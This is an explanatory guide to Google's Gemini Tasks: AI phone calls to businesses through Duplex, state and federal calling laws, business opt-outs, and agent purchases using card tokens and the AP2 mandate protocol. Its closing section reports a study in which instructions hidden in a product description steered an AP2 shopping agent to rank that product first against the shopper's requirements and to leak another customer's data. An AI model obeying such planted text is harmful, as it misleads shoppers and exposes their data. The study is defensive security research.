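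Simultaneous calls can also force Gemini to decide on one offer before it has heard the others. Suppose the first dealership offers 8:30 on Friday while the second still has Gemini on hold. If Gemini accepts, it has to drop the second call or risk booking twice, but if it waits for the second offer, the first dealership may hang up. Newsroom America doesn't explain how Gemini dealt with this.

A user can settle the matter in the request:

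> Call the two nearest Honda dealerships about a service for our 2019 Odyssey. The check engine light is on. Accept the first appointment on Friday between 8 and 10 am, and don't book at the other dealership. If neither has one, tell me the earliest times they offered and don't book anything.

This request gets a quick booking but doesn't let the user compare prices first. Someone who cares more about the price could tell Gemini to collect quotes from both businesses without booking, then make the booking in a second call.

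*Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (Technopolis News, 2026) also describes the dealership calls, but both it and Newsroom America rely on Woodward's post. The five-minute figure therefore comes from a single errand and doesn't show how long a typical call takes.

### A later table and a deposit

GeekRadar uses a restaurant booking to explain the limits of the brief. If the user wants a table at 7:00 and the restaurant can offer only 7:30, whether Gemini may accept depends on what the user approved before the call. If the restaurant asks for a deposit, Gemini can't pay it, even if the brief allows it.

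For an invented booking, the user might write:

> Call Rosa's and book a table for four on Friday 11 December at 7 pm, under the name Reyes. 7:30 is fine, but nothing later. The table must be indoors, with room for a stroller. Don't join a waiting list. If they want a deposit, ask how much it is, how I can pay and how long they'll hold the table.

| The restaurant's answer | What Gemini should do under this brief |
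|---|---|
| A table indoors at 7:30 | Accept it |
| A table at 8:15 | End the call and report the offer |
| A table at 7:00 on the terrace | End the call and report the offer |
| A place on the waiting list | Decline and report back |
| A table at 7:30 with a $40 deposit | Ask about the terms, then leave the payment to the user |

If a request is too narrow, Gemini may turn down a table that the user would have taken. If it ends the call after being offered 8:15, for example, the restaurant may give that table to someone else before the user calls back. Users can avoid this by including the latest time they would accept. A request that is too loose, such as "any time that evening", would allow Gemini to accept 10 pm.

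GeekRadar, citing Google's instructions for users of the calling feature, reports that Gemini can't give a card number or pay over the phone. *Google整合Gemini與Duplex 推AI代打電話預約功能* (何, 2026), citing Google's release notes, reports that Gemini never reveals payment information or sensitive account data during a call.

Gemini can't give out payment details over the phone even if the user approves, although approval is enough for purchases on websites. If a restaurant insists on a card, the user has to call back or pay through a link, if the restaurant sends one.

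### How Duplex works now

Google Research published *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* on 20 November 2026, three days after the free release. Its three authors include Yaniv Leviathan and Yossi Matias of Google Research. The main change they describe is in how Duplex learns to handle a new kind of call.

In 2018, Duplex used a separate dialogue model for each kind of call. Google trained each model on calls from one line of business, according to GeekRadar. A restaurant model could learn how hosts ask about party size and offer another time, but it couldn't handle a call about a minivan's warning light. For that, Google would have needed many new examples of calls to garages.

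By 2022, Google was using LaMDA, one of its earlier language models, on live calls. A language model learns from a very large body of text and can respond to wording that no one anticipated. Google still used other software to track each call's progress. In a restaurant booking, such software might record that the host had agreed to the date but not the time.

Duplex now works from a written description of the errand, including the alternatives the user would accept. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 models, including Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, handle the understanding, planning and conversation, but doesn't specify which model does which job. Hydrogen is the fast model that runs the free version of Tasks.

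*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Neon as a model for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. Google announced it on 18 November, a day after it released the calling feature. Free users can't choose Neon for their tasks, but if Faisal's account is right, it may still help with their phone calls.

In the dealership errand, understanding would mean recognising that "we can squeeze you in first thing" is an offer of an early appointment. Planning would mean checking that offer against the brief and the calendar, then deciding whether to accept it or ask for an exact time. The system then has to phrase its decision and say it aloud. A 2018 model could do something similar for restaurant bookings, but only because Google had trained it for that task. Gemini can attempt the same steps for a garage or a pet groomer without a separate model for each.

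This flexibility also makes the brief more important, because it needs to set explicit limits on what the model may accept. A model trained only to book tables was unlikely to agree to anything else, but a general model can discuss almost any offer a business makes, such as an extra service or a different product.

### Turn-taking, delay and noise

During a phone call, Gemini has to detect from sound alone when the other person has finished speaking. This problem doesn't arise with a booking form, which the user can take as long as they need to fill in.

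A program can't rely on silence alone to detect when someone has finished speaking. If a host says "Let me check" and is quiet for four seconds while looking at the diary, a program that replies after one second of silence will interrupt. A program that always waits five seconds will leave the host wondering after each question whether the line has gone dead. The program also has to use the host's words and tone of voice to distinguish a pause after "Let me check" from one after "Is that all right?", which needs an answer.

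Delay makes this harder. People in conversation typically leave only about a fifth of a second between turns. In that time, an automated caller has to process the last words, choose a reply and start speaking, and the sound has to travel to and from Google's computers. A larger model may choose better replies but usually takes longer. That is one reason to use a fast model such as Hydrogen for calls, although Google may have had others.

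Noise can affect both when Gemini speaks and how well it understands the other person. A second voice may come from a customer at the counter, and Gemini shouldn't answer it. Traditional phone lines also cut off the highest frequencies of speech, which makes consonants such as "f" and "s" harder to tell apart. Numbers in a booking are especially easy to mishear, since "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike even on a good line. To catch mistakes, a user can ask in the brief for Gemini to repeat the date, time and party size before hanging up.

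According to GeekRadar, Google uses specialist audio and timing models alongside Gemini so that the AI caller can stop talking when the other person starts. Faisal writes that the whole calling system runs on Gemini 4 models. The two accounts are compatible if Gemini generates the words and the specialist models help time them, but Faisal doesn't mention the specialist models.

GeekRadar points out that Google Research gives no success rate for bookings in noisy restaurants. The closest recent figure is for a different product, Gemini 4 Live, a voice model announced on 2 December. Levytam (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation*, reports that it starts speaking in 0.39 seconds in Google's tests. That is about twice the usual gap between human speakers. Google has not said that Tasks uses this model for calls, and phone network delay could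 make the gap longer.

### Call for Me on the Pixel 11

Google has another feature that phones businesses, Call for Me, which is easy to confuse with this one. It was released on 24 September 2026 as an early preview for Google's Pixel 11 smartphone. *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (Oberoi, 2026) gives the example of a customer who has ordered one pizza and asks Gemini to call the restaurant and add another.

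| | Phone calls in Tasks | Call for Me |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Adults in the US with a personal account, including free users | Paying Gemini subscribers in the US with a Pixel 11 and the test version of Google's Phone app |
| Where it works | Gemini on the web or in the mobile app | The Pixel 11 |
| Number the business sees | Not stated, probably one of Google's | Not stated, probably the user's own |
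| Transcript | Available after the call | Live during the call, on the phone's screen |
| Taking over the call | No such option reported | Possible at any point |
| Introduction | An AI or automated system calling from Google | An AI assistant calling on the user's behalf |

The entries for the caller's number are inferences from how each feature works. Call for Me is part of the Phone app on the user's handset, so it probably uses that phone's line. A user can start a Tasks call from a web browser with no phone nearby, so Google probably places it from one of its own numbers. If so, a garage that returns a missed call might not reach the user, so it is sensible to include a callback number in the brief.

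The option to take over is most useful when a call raises something the instructions don't cover. If a restaurant wants a deposit, a Call for Me user who is following the transcript can join the call and decide, while a Tasks user finds out afterwards and has to start again. But following a live transcript takes up some of the time the feature is meant to save.

Call for Me combines two older Pixel tools. Direct My Call shows a phone menu's options on the screen, and Hold for Me waits on hold and alerts the user when a person answers. With either one, the user still had to place the call and do the talking. According to Google's help page, Hold for Me records and transcribes the business's side, tells the representative that it is doing so, and stops recording when the user returns. The audio stays on the phone unless the user chooses to share it. Google may handle recordings differently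 in Call for Me, which also speaks for the user.

Lilly (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold* that Call for Me can also ask about opening hours, stock and the price of a service. Lilly, who hadn't yet tested it, called it a "spiritual successor" to Duplex. Since November, that description has fit Tasks better, because Google uses Duplex itself for Tasks calls.

### From the 2018 demonstration to Tasks

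Google first showed Duplex at its developer conference in May 2018. The system booked restaurant tables and hair appointments in a voice so natural that critics asked whether the people who answered knew they were speaking to a machine. Google responded by having Duplex identify itself. In an early demonstration for Digital Trends, it began the call by saying who was calling and that it was recording.

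Duplex also relied on people. In 2019, Google told *The New York Times* that people placed about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15% of the calls that the automated system began. People were therefore involved in roughly 36% of all calls (25% plus 15% of the remaining 75%). Google said a person placed one call because the company didn't have enough information to know whether the restaurant took reservations.

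In *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, Google later reported that Duplex had completed more than a million bookings. The total is evidence of heavy use but not of reliability, because Google didn't give the number of attempts or separate out the bookings that people had helped to complete.

The range of calls grew slowly. Android Authority's *What is Google Duplex and how do you use it?* (2024) reported that by April 2024, Duplex worked in most of the US and several other countries, and had expanded from restaurant reservations to general appointments and restaurant waiting times. Google then combined it with Gemini for "Ask for Me", a feature in Search that called businesses such as pet groomers and texted the user their prices and available times. PhoneArena's *Google's "Ask for Me" is ready to call some stores for you* reported that the caller announced itself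 as an AI from Google.

Another version in Search calls nearby shops to check whether they have a product in stock. The user searches for something like "toys near me", chooses the option to have Google check, answers a few questions and receives a summary by text or email after the calls (Google, 2025). Google sets the questions according to the product, so the user has to fit the request to them. In Tasks, the user writes the request freely and can combine the call with other steps, such as checking the calendar.

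It is unclear how much humans are involved in the calls today. Faisal and GeekRadar mention no human callers when describing the new system, but neither says Google has confirmed that there are none. Google's help page for businesses says that Google monitors and records its automated calls for quality assurance. This could mean that employees listen to some calls, but the page doesn't describe anyone taking over. It also mentions occasional "manual calls", which Google makes to confirm a business's information, not to run errands for users.

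Human callers would not be unusual in this industry. Meta recently tested a similar service with its Muse AI. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) reports that when businesses hung up on the AI, Meta tried having human contractors make some of the calls, but ran into privacy concerns and problems with some of the call centres. A Tasks user can't rule out that a person at Google will hear or read a call, which is another reason to leave private details out of the brief.

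## Where the calls are unavailable and what the called business can do

Gemini doesn't make calls for Tasks in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska. Rijo found the list in a footnote to Woodward's post, which describes calling as "not currently available" in those states. The exclusion applies only to calls, so a user in Minneapolis can still have Gemini find garages, compare their opening hours and draft an email, but must make any calls themselves.

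### Whose location counts

The footnote doesn't specify whether the user or the business must be outside the five states. When Google expanded Duplex in 2019, 9to5Google wrote that Pixel owners "in supported States" could use it, which suggests the user's location mattered. In July 2025, Google excluded the same five states from a calling feature in Search. PYMNTS's *Google Adds AI-Powered Local Business Calling to Search* described that release as going to "users and businesses" in the rest of the country, so both locations may count.

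The business's location probably matters more legally than the user's, because a state's rules on automated calls generally protect people who answer the phone there. It is safest to assume that Gemini won't call if either the user or the business is in an excluded state. Someone in Fargo, North Dakota, shouldn't count on it to phone a garage across the river in Moorhead, Minnesota.

### How the list has changed

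Google has excluded some states from Duplex since its first wide release. The Verge's *Google Duplex automated restaurant reservations expand to 43 US states* (2019) listed seven excluded states. 9to5Google recorded the states added that spring. By April 2021 only Louisiana was still excluded, according to The Verge's *Google’s AI reservation service Duplex is now available in 49 states*.

| Date | Service | States without calls |
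|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Duplex in Google Assistant | Indiana, Kentucky, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska, Texas |
| April 2019 | Duplex in Google Assistant | The same states except Texas |
| May 2019 | Duplex in Google Assistant | Kentucky, Louisiana |
| April 2021 | Duplex in Google Assistant | Louisiana |
| July 2025 | Calls from Google Search | Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska |
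| November 2026 | Calls in Tasks | The same five |

Google blamed the law for the earlier gaps. In 2019 it told The Verge that it wanted to "carefully respect local/state laws". Two years later it said it had added features, such as a call-back number for businesses, to make Duplex legal in some states, and had waited for the law to change in others. It attributed Louisiana's exclusion to local laws but didn't specify which.

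Neither the footnote nor Google's help page for businesses gives a reason for the current list. State law is still the most likely explanation, but this is an inference.

### What the state laws require

The laws of Indiana and Minnesota fit Gemini's calls best. Both restrict the "automatic dialing-announcing device", which they define, in nearly the same words, as equipment that selects and dials phone numbers and delivers a prerecorded or synthesised voice message. A caller may use one only if the phone line's subscriber has agreed to receive the message, or if a live operator speaks first and gets that agreement. Both states exempt some calls, including those to subscribers who have a current business relationship with the caller. Minnesota also bans the use of these devices before 9 am and after 9 pm.

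Gemini speaks in a synthesised voice, and in Woodward's minivan errand it also chose which numbers to call. A garage that has never heard of these calls has arguably not agreed to them. Google could have a person ask for permission at the start of each call, but that would remove most of the automation. According to The Verge, Google was saying by October 2020 that 99% of Duplex calls were fully automated.

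Google would have arguments too. Legislators wrote both laws decades before Duplex, with mass recorded messages in mind, and a court might decide that a two-way conversation isn't a "message". If the user is already a customer of the garage, the exemption for business relationships might also apply, depending on whether the court regarded Google or the user as the caller.

Montana forbids using automated systems to dial numbers and play recorded messages for certain purposes, including selling, gathering data and "soliciting information". Asking a dog groomer for a price could count as soliciting information, while booking a table is less likely to. Montana allows the call if a live operator gets permission first. Nebraska's Public Service Commission regulates automatic dialling devices and issues permits for them. Both states' laws refer to recorded messages, but Duplex composes its sentences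 during the call, so it is debatable whether either law covers it.

Louisiana also regulates automated calls, but chiefly sales calls, and a customer's request for an appointment isn't one. Its place on Google's list is therefore the hardest of the five to explain from state statutes, even though Louisiana has been on every version.

The changes to the list of excluded states only partly support the legal explanation. Google made the calls available in Indiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska together in May 2019, and all four had lost them again by July 2025, which suggests a common cause. But their laws on automatic dialling were already in force when Duplex was calling businesses there. Texas and Kentucky also regulate automatic dialling and aren't on the present list, so such a law can't be enough by itself to exclude a state.

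The restrictions may reflect a change in the calls. In 2019 the user named a restaurant and Duplex phoned it. In the 2025 Search feature, Google contacts several businesses the user hasn't named, which is closer to a machine that selects and dials numbers. Google may also have become more cautious after a 2024 federal ruling on AI voices. Neither theory explains why Google also excludes bookings with a single named business, unless it wanted the same exclusions for every kind of call.

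### Federal rules on AI voices

The main federal law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls made with an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that administers the law, ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. The ruling confirmed that AI calls are subject to the existing restrictions, but it didn't ban such calls. The restrictions depend mainly on the kind of line being called.

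| Line | Federal consent rule for an artificial voice |
|---|---|
| Ordinary business landline | No general requirement for consent |
| Mobile phone, including one used for work | The caller needs prior consent, except in an emergency |
| Home landline | The caller needs prior consent, with exemptions for some calls that aren't advertising |

A call to a car dealership's front desk therefore raises few federal problems, but many small businesses use a mobile phone. The FCC has long treated people who give out their number as having agreed to certain calls on it. A groomer who publishes a mobile number for customers has arguably agreed to hear from them, but it is less clear whether that covers an AI voice calling for a customer. This matters to Google because the person called can sue for $500 per unlawful call, and a court can triple that if the caller knowingly broke the law.

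The FCC's reading isn't final either. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts don't have to follow the agency's interpretation of this law. A judge could therefore disagree with the FCC about whether a live conversation with an AI uses an "artificial voice".

Since April 2025, FCC rules have also required callers who rely on consent to honour, within ten business days, any reasonable request to stop. In August 2024 the agency proposed rules specifically for AI calls, which would require a disclosure at the start of the call. The proposed rules aren't binding, but Gemini's opening announcement already provides that kind of disclosure.

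Google avoids much of the law on calls to consumers by limiting Tasks to verified businesses. It may not keep to that limit in Call for Me, the separate Pixel 11 feature. Schenck (2026), in *Forget booking restaurant reservations*, reports signs that Google could let Gemini phone a user's friends and family to pass on information or ask questions. Those calls would mostly reach personal mobiles, where the consent rule applies.

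### Consent to recording

Agreeing to receive a call is legally separate from agreeing to have it recorded. Federal law and most states allow recording if one party to the conversation consents. About a dozen states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require everyone on a private call to consent or at least to know about the recording.

If the person who answers hears Gemini's recording notice and keeps talking, courts will usually treat that as consent. Someone who objects can ask that the customer make the call instead. The Verge pointed out in 2019 that people are used to hearing such notices when they phone a company, but that it feels different when an automated system calls them.

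Recording laws don't explain the list of excluded states. Of the five, only Montana generally requires everyone on the call to know it is being recorded, and Google makes calls in California and the other states with strict recording laws.

### Recognising a call

After Gemini's opening notice, a call on a customer's behalf should be an ordinary enquiry about an appointment, a price or a waiting time. Google also phones businesses on its own behalf to check their opening hours or whether an item in heavy demand is in stock.

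A fraudster could play the same notice. A real booking call doesn't require a password, a verification code or a fee for appearing on Google, so staff should hang up on a caller who asks for one. For a valuable booking, they can ask for the customer's phone number and confirm the booking with the customer directly.

Blake (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait*, reports that Google places Call for Me's AI calls from the user's own mobile number and that Gemini gives the user's name. To the business, the call therefore looks like one from any other customer. If the user takes over partway through, Gemini announces the change first.

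### Opting out

Businesses receive Google's calls by default and have to opt out to stop them. The quickest way is to tell the caller, with a phrase Google suggests such as "Please stop calling my business." Google's instructions don't restrict this to the owner, so an employee annoyed by one call may be able to end them all. An owner who values the bookings may want to tell staff not to opt out.

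The owner can also change the settings in Business Profile, the tool for managing a company's listing on Search and Maps:

1. Open the Business Profile and select "More".
2. Select "Business Profile settings", then "Advanced settings".
3. Find "Google automated calls and text messages" and switch off the unwanted kinds.

The settings are more precise than a spoken request because they separate customers' errands from Google's own checks.

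| Kind of call | How to stop it |
|---|---|
| Bookings and questions on behalf of customers | Switch off "Bookings and inquiries from customers" |
| Checks that the listing is accurate | Switch off "Keep your profile up to date" |
| Calls that map the business's phone menu | Call +1-650-206-5555 and leave the business's name and number, with a request to opt out |
| Manual calls to confirm business information | None given; they may continue occasionally after an opt-out |

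A third switch, "Post to your profile on your behalf", controls what Google adds to the listing. Google also has a form for reporting problems with automated calls.

These opt-outs probably cover Tasks. Google's instructions mention only Search and Maps, and the versions from April and July 2026 predate calling in Tasks. But Faisal reports that businesses can refuse Tasks calls in the same two ways, through Business Profile or during the call. The switch for "customers" is also broad enough to include Tasks calls, and Google would have little reason to keep a separate list for each product that uses Duplex. A business that wants to be sure can switch off the setting and also refuse the next Tasks call aloud.

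The opt-outs may not stop Call for Me, because those calls come from customers' own phones. Nor do the opt-outs apply to other companies, so a restaurant that has opted out of Google's calls could still get calls from Meta's Muse.

### What the calls bring and what they cost

Google argues that answering the calls is free for businesses and can bring in customers. A shop that confirms it has a toy in stock may get a sale from someone who would otherwise have ordered it online. But Google gives no figures for how many calls lead to a visit or a purchase.

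Answering these calls takes staff time, which is easy to underestimate because one errand can produce several calls. If a user asks for quotes from five groomers, all five answer the phone and at most one gets the job. In Search, a price request doesn't create a booking. Google tells customers to contact the business themselves after they receive the information, so the groomer who gets the job may have to take a second call.

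Suppose a salon receives ten such calls a day and each takes two minutes. That is 20 minutes of work, or $6 for a receptionist paid $18 an hour. One extra $60 haircut would easily cover those wages. The calls may cost the salon more than the wages if the person answering is also cutting hair, or if a customer who is ready to book can't get through.

Google promises to limit the number of calls it makes "for the same info", but it doesn't publish the limit or define the late-night and early-morning hours that it avoids. Because the limit applies to calls for the same information, Google could still call a business ten times if ten customers ask for ten different services.

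Free-form requests in Tasks could also make the calls longer. When a Search user picks "bath" or "nail trimming", two of the set options a Google spokesperson described to PYMNTS, a groomer's staff can answer almost by rote. With Tasks, they might get a call about an elderly dog that bites, needs medicated shampoo and can only come on Thursdays. The customer behind such a call may be more serious, though.

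The Verge found that restaurants often mistook Duplex calls for spam, and TechSpot reported that businesses hung up on Meta's AI caller. A user whose errand fails this way is better off phoning the business personally, since a second automated call is likely to annoy the staff more.

A business can reduce the calls without turning customers away. Since Gemini phones when it can't complete a request online, a working booking page and up-to-date prices and opening hours should remove the need for many simple calls. Blocking AI agents from the website may lead to more calls. A restaurant that still wants bookings by phone could leave the customer setting on, switch off the listing checks, and tell staff which details to get from an AI caller: the customer's name, a number to call if there's a problem, and any request the kitchen needs to know about in advance.

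## Letting Gemini pay with a card

Gemini can buy from an online shop with a card saved in Google Pay, but it can't pay during a phone call. The user describes the item and can set a spending cap, then approves the order before Gemini places it. The receipt appears in Google Wallet, Google's app for cards, tickets and passes.

### Choosing the product

Woodward's own example is buying a USB-C charger. Newsroom America reports that Gemini compared chargers, asked which wattage and colour Woodward wanted, and checked out through Google Pay. It also found a discount code that saved an extra $10. The account doesn't include the shop or the price, so readers can't tell whether Gemini found the best deal.

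The discount code is new. Google Pay already had a feature called Agentic checkout, which buys an item for the user at selected US shops, but Google said in June that it didn't support promo codes or loyalty rewards. Woodward's purchase may have used a newer version, or Gemini may have typed the code into the shop's own checkout page.

For a similar purchase, a user might write:

> Buy a white USB-C wall charger of at least 65 watts for my laptop. It must be new, and sold by the maker or a large retailer. Spend no more than $40, including tax and shipping. Use a discount code if you find one, but don't sign me up for a membership to get it. If the total is over $40, stop and tell me.

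The wattage matters because a phone charger may charge a laptop slowly or not at all. The condition about the seller rules out unknown traders, who often have the cheapest listings on large marketplaces.

Users can also buy some products in an ordinary Gemini chat. Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps* describes a "Buy" button on eligible products. The user checks an order form prefilled with their card and address, then selects "Pay with GPay". Google excludes products that require an ID check, such as alcohol and tobacco, as well as some digital goods. It hasn't said whether Tasks has the same exclusions. The button is quicker for someone who already knows what to buy, while Tasks suits a purchase that needs research first.

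### Setting a $40 cap

According to Newsroom America, the user can set a "hard spending cap" in advance. Google doesn't say whether the cap includes tax and shipping, which can decide whether a purchase goes ahead. Suppose the charger costs $34.99, sales tax is 8%, and shipping is $5.99, untaxed.

| Stage | Calculation | Total | Within $40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | None | $34.99 | Yes |
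| Shop adds tax | $34.99 × 1.08 | $37.79 | Yes |
| Shop adds shipping | $37.79 + $5.99 | $43.78 | No, $3.78 over |

The purchase should stop when the shop adds shipping, before Gemini submits the payment. Gemini could then look for free shipping or a cheaper charger, or ask the user to raise the cap. A $10 discount code applied before tax would also bring the total under the cap, to $32.98. Without a discount, the most expensive charger the user could buy costs $31.49, which tax and shipping bring to exactly $40.00.

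If the cap covered only the listed price, Gemini could place the $43.78 order without exceeding it, so the user should write "including tax and shipping" in the request and check the final total before approving.

Google's payment rules suggest that the user's spending cap includes tax and shipping. Tasks uses the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for proving that a user authorised an agent's purchase. AP2 applies spending limits to the final payment, and the total in a shop's checkout includes tax and shipping, according to AP2's guide for merchants. With a $40 cap, a charge of $43.78 would therefore fail the check. But Google hasn't confirmed that Tasks converts the user's cap into an AP2 limit.

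It is also unclear whether the cap applies to each payment or to the whole task. AP2 has separate limits for the two. With a $40 limit per payment, Gemini could place two $22 orders and spend $44. Someone who asks for several items should state a total.

### Approving and paying

Google designed Gemini to pause before it clicks "Buy", and Rijo notes that it sometimes leaves the final click to the user. Before approving, the user should check the exact model, the seller, the quantity, the delivery address, the total and anything the shop has added, such as a warranty or a repeat delivery.

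The price may change between approval and payment. Agentic checkout completes a purchase only if the final price is no higher than the total the user confirmed. Google published that rule before Tasks could make purchases. If Tasks follows it too, a user who approves a $37.79 order can't be charged $43.78 for it.

To use Google Pay, the user needs a card and an address saved in their Google account. Agentic checkout also required a US address and a participating shop that accepted Google Pay. At other shops, the user may have to take over the browser and enter the card details. The shop then usually receives the real card number, without the protection of a payment token.

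For some purchases in Gemini, Google Pay also offers instalments from outside lenders. The user chooses a plan and accepts the lender's terms on the shop's website. A spending cap on the charger may not cover interest or late fees, so the user should check the lender's terms for those charges.

### Receipts, tracking and failed orders

Google puts receipts and delivery tracking for Tasks purchases in Google Wallet. Rijo reports that Google released Wallet for iPhones in the US on the same day as the free version of Tasks. iPhone users can see receipts and track packages in the app, but can't use it to tap and pay in shops.

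The user should also keep the shop's confirmation email in case something goes wrong. Google warns that an error message can appear after a purchase made with the "Buy" button even if the order succeeded. It advises users to check "My orders" in their Google account, then look for an email from the shop. Someone who immediately asks Gemini to try again could end up with two chargers. Deleting an order from "My orders" doesn't cancel it.

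Wallet has a separate connection to Gemini that is easy to mistake for the payment feature. *Gemini can now dig into your Google Wallet to analyze your spending* (Sood, 2026) reports that this connection lets Gemini read saved passes and loyalty cards. Users can also link their bank accounts through Plaid, a company that connects financial accounts to apps, and have Gemini suggest a budget. The connection can't make purchases, so a user who only wants Gemini to buy a charger has no reason to link a bank account.

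### How payment tokens protect a card

A payment token is a number that stands in for a card number. When a customer adds a card to a service such as Google Pay, the card network usually issues the token after their bank agrees. The network records which card the token represents.

The shop receives the token, usually with a code that works for one payment. It may see the card's last four digits but doesn't get the full number. When the shop requests $37.79, the network matches the token to the card and asks the bank to approve the charge.

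A network can restrict a token to one device or shop and decline it anywhere else. For purchases by AI agents, it can also link the token to a particular agent or to an approved amount. Under AP2, the service that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet, issues a token only after checking the user's authorisation. The shop's payment processor must then check that the token belongs to the order. Google Cloud tells developers that the shopping agent never handles the real card number.

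These limits make a token much less useful to a thief. Someone who steals a card number and expiry date from a shop's database can try them at other shops, but a stolen token that works only for a $37.79 order at the charger shop will fail anywhere else. The bank can also cancel the token without replacing the card.

A token doesn't prevent every unwanted purchase. A thief who takes over the user's Google account might be able to make new purchases with the saved card. If Gemini chooses the wrong charger, the payment is still valid.

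### What Visa, Mastercard and American Express contribute

According to Newsroom America, Google worked with all three networks on tokens for Tasks, but only for "supported cards". Each network matches the token to the card and sends the charge to the bank that issued it. Each also adds something of its own to purchases by AI agents.

Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. The service registers and verifies AI agents and gives them "Agentic Tokens", which let the network and the bank recognise when an agent makes a purchase. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that Mastercard was rolling out the service globally.

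Visa announced a similar programme, Intelligent Commerce, in the same month. It combines tokens for agents with spending limits set by the cardholder. In October 2025 Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets an agent identify itself to a shop's website with a signed message. The shop can then tell a customer's agent from a malicious program.

American Express runs a payment network and also issues most of its own cards in the US, so it can match the token, approve the charge and handle a dispute itself. For a Visa or Mastercard, the customer's bank approves the charge and is the one to contact about a dispute.

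Google hasn't specified whether Tasks uses Agent Pay, Intelligent Commerce or only the networks' ordinary tokens. Users keep their card's points, cashback and purchase protection. Purchase protection typically covers theft or damage soon after a purchase, so it wouldn't help if the agent ordered the wrong colour.

### The records in the Agent Payments Protocol

A token lets a shop charge a card, but it doesn't prove what the user agreed to buy. AP2 adds that proof with digital signatures. A signature is a code made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a record and whether it has changed since.

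Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is taking over work on the standard, according to AP2's website.

*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current AP2 specification, calls a signed authorisation a "mandate". A Checkout Mandate covers the goods, and a Payment Mandate covers the money. Each can be "open", setting limits for a future purchase, or "closed", authorising one particular order.

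| Record | What it contains | Who signs if the user is present | Who signs if the user is absent | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | What the user asked for, including any limits on products, shops and price | Not needed | User | Shop checks the goods; payment companies check the money |
| Shop's checkout | Items in the cart and the total | Shop | Shop | Shop, against the Checkout Mandate |
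| Closed Checkout Mandate | Permission to buy that cart | User | Agent | Shop |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Amount charged, shop and card | User | Agent | Payment companies |

The payment companies are the provider that holds the card details, the shop's payment processor and, in some cases, the card network. The "user" signature can come from the user's own key, or the company that provides the agent can sign for the user after getting their approval.

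If the user is present, the charger purchase would go through these steps:

1. Gemini fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout with the items and the total.
2. Gemini prepares the two closed mandates, and an approval screen shows them to the user.
3. The user approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates.
4. The provider that holds the card details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token.
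5. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the current cart, its payment processor checks the token, and the payment goes through.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

AP2 doesn't allow an AI model to run the approval screen. If one did, an attacker who misled the model might make the screen show $37.79 while the user signed for $43.78.

Both closed mandates also contain the same hash, a short code calculated from the shop's signed checkout. If the product or price changes, the hash changes too, and the payment fails the check. An attacker therefore can't use a user's approval for a charger to buy a television.

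One company can fill several of these roles. Google could supply the agent, the approval screen and the wallet that holds the card. That would be simpler for users, but shops would then depend on Google to keep the AI model from accessing the signing key, as AP2 requires.

### Buying while the user is away

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The user won't be there to approve the final order, so they sign open mandates in advance. Before they sign, the agent must restate its interpretation of the request, and the user must confirm it.

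For the charger, the open mandates could list two acceptable models, a quantity of one, three permitted shops and a maximum of $40. Gemini could later fill a cart and sign the closed mandates with its own key. The shop would check the model and quantity against the user's limits. The payment companies would check the amount and would have to refuse a $43.78 order even if Gemini had signed it.

AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. Unless the user has authorised repeat purchases, the agent can't try another shop with the same mandates until it receives a signed rejection from the first. This is to avoid buying the charger twice. A shop that isn't sure it can meet the user's conditions can ask the user to return and approve the order directly.

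### Which parts Tasks uses

Google has confirmed that purchases in Tasks use AP2 and card tokens. It hasn't said which version of AP2 they use or confirmed that Tasks can use open mandates to buy things while the user is away. The pause before "Buy" suggests that the user has to be available. If Tasks were scheduled to buy the charger when its price falls, it would probably find the offer and then wait for approval, and the price may rise again before the user responds.

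Tasks may also not use every record in the specification. If the user approves the final cart, AP2 often allows an ordinary online checkout to replace the exchange of mandates. For checkout inside Gemini, AP2's website recommends that merchants use the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for product listings, checkouts and order updates. It presents AP2 as an addition for purchases made while the user is away.

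Google plans to integrate UCP into Gemini next, according to Newsroom America. Gemini could then receive the total directly from the shop instead of reading it from a web page, which should make a spending cap easier to enforce. UCP could also give Gemini an approved way to order from some shops that block agents on their websites. Google says merchants can keep their existing Google Pay set-up. UCP includes AP2's signed mandates only when both the shop and the agent's platform support them.

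### Security tests of the protocol

Researchers have shown that an attacker can influence a purchase without breaking AP2's signatures by misleading the AI model while it chooses the product. The user or agent then signs a valid order for the wrong thing.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent based on AP2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. They asked it for basketball shoes ten times under normal conditions, and its recommendations were relevant. When they hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the choice clearly contradicted the shopper's requirements. In a separate test, the agent exposed another customer's data in two of ten trials.

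The ranking result is strong evidence that that agent had the weakness, but ten trials with one shopping request can't show how often it would affect real purchases. The researchers used their own software and invented data, not Google's product. Gemini 4 Hydrogen is much newer, and Google filters for planted instructions in Tasks.

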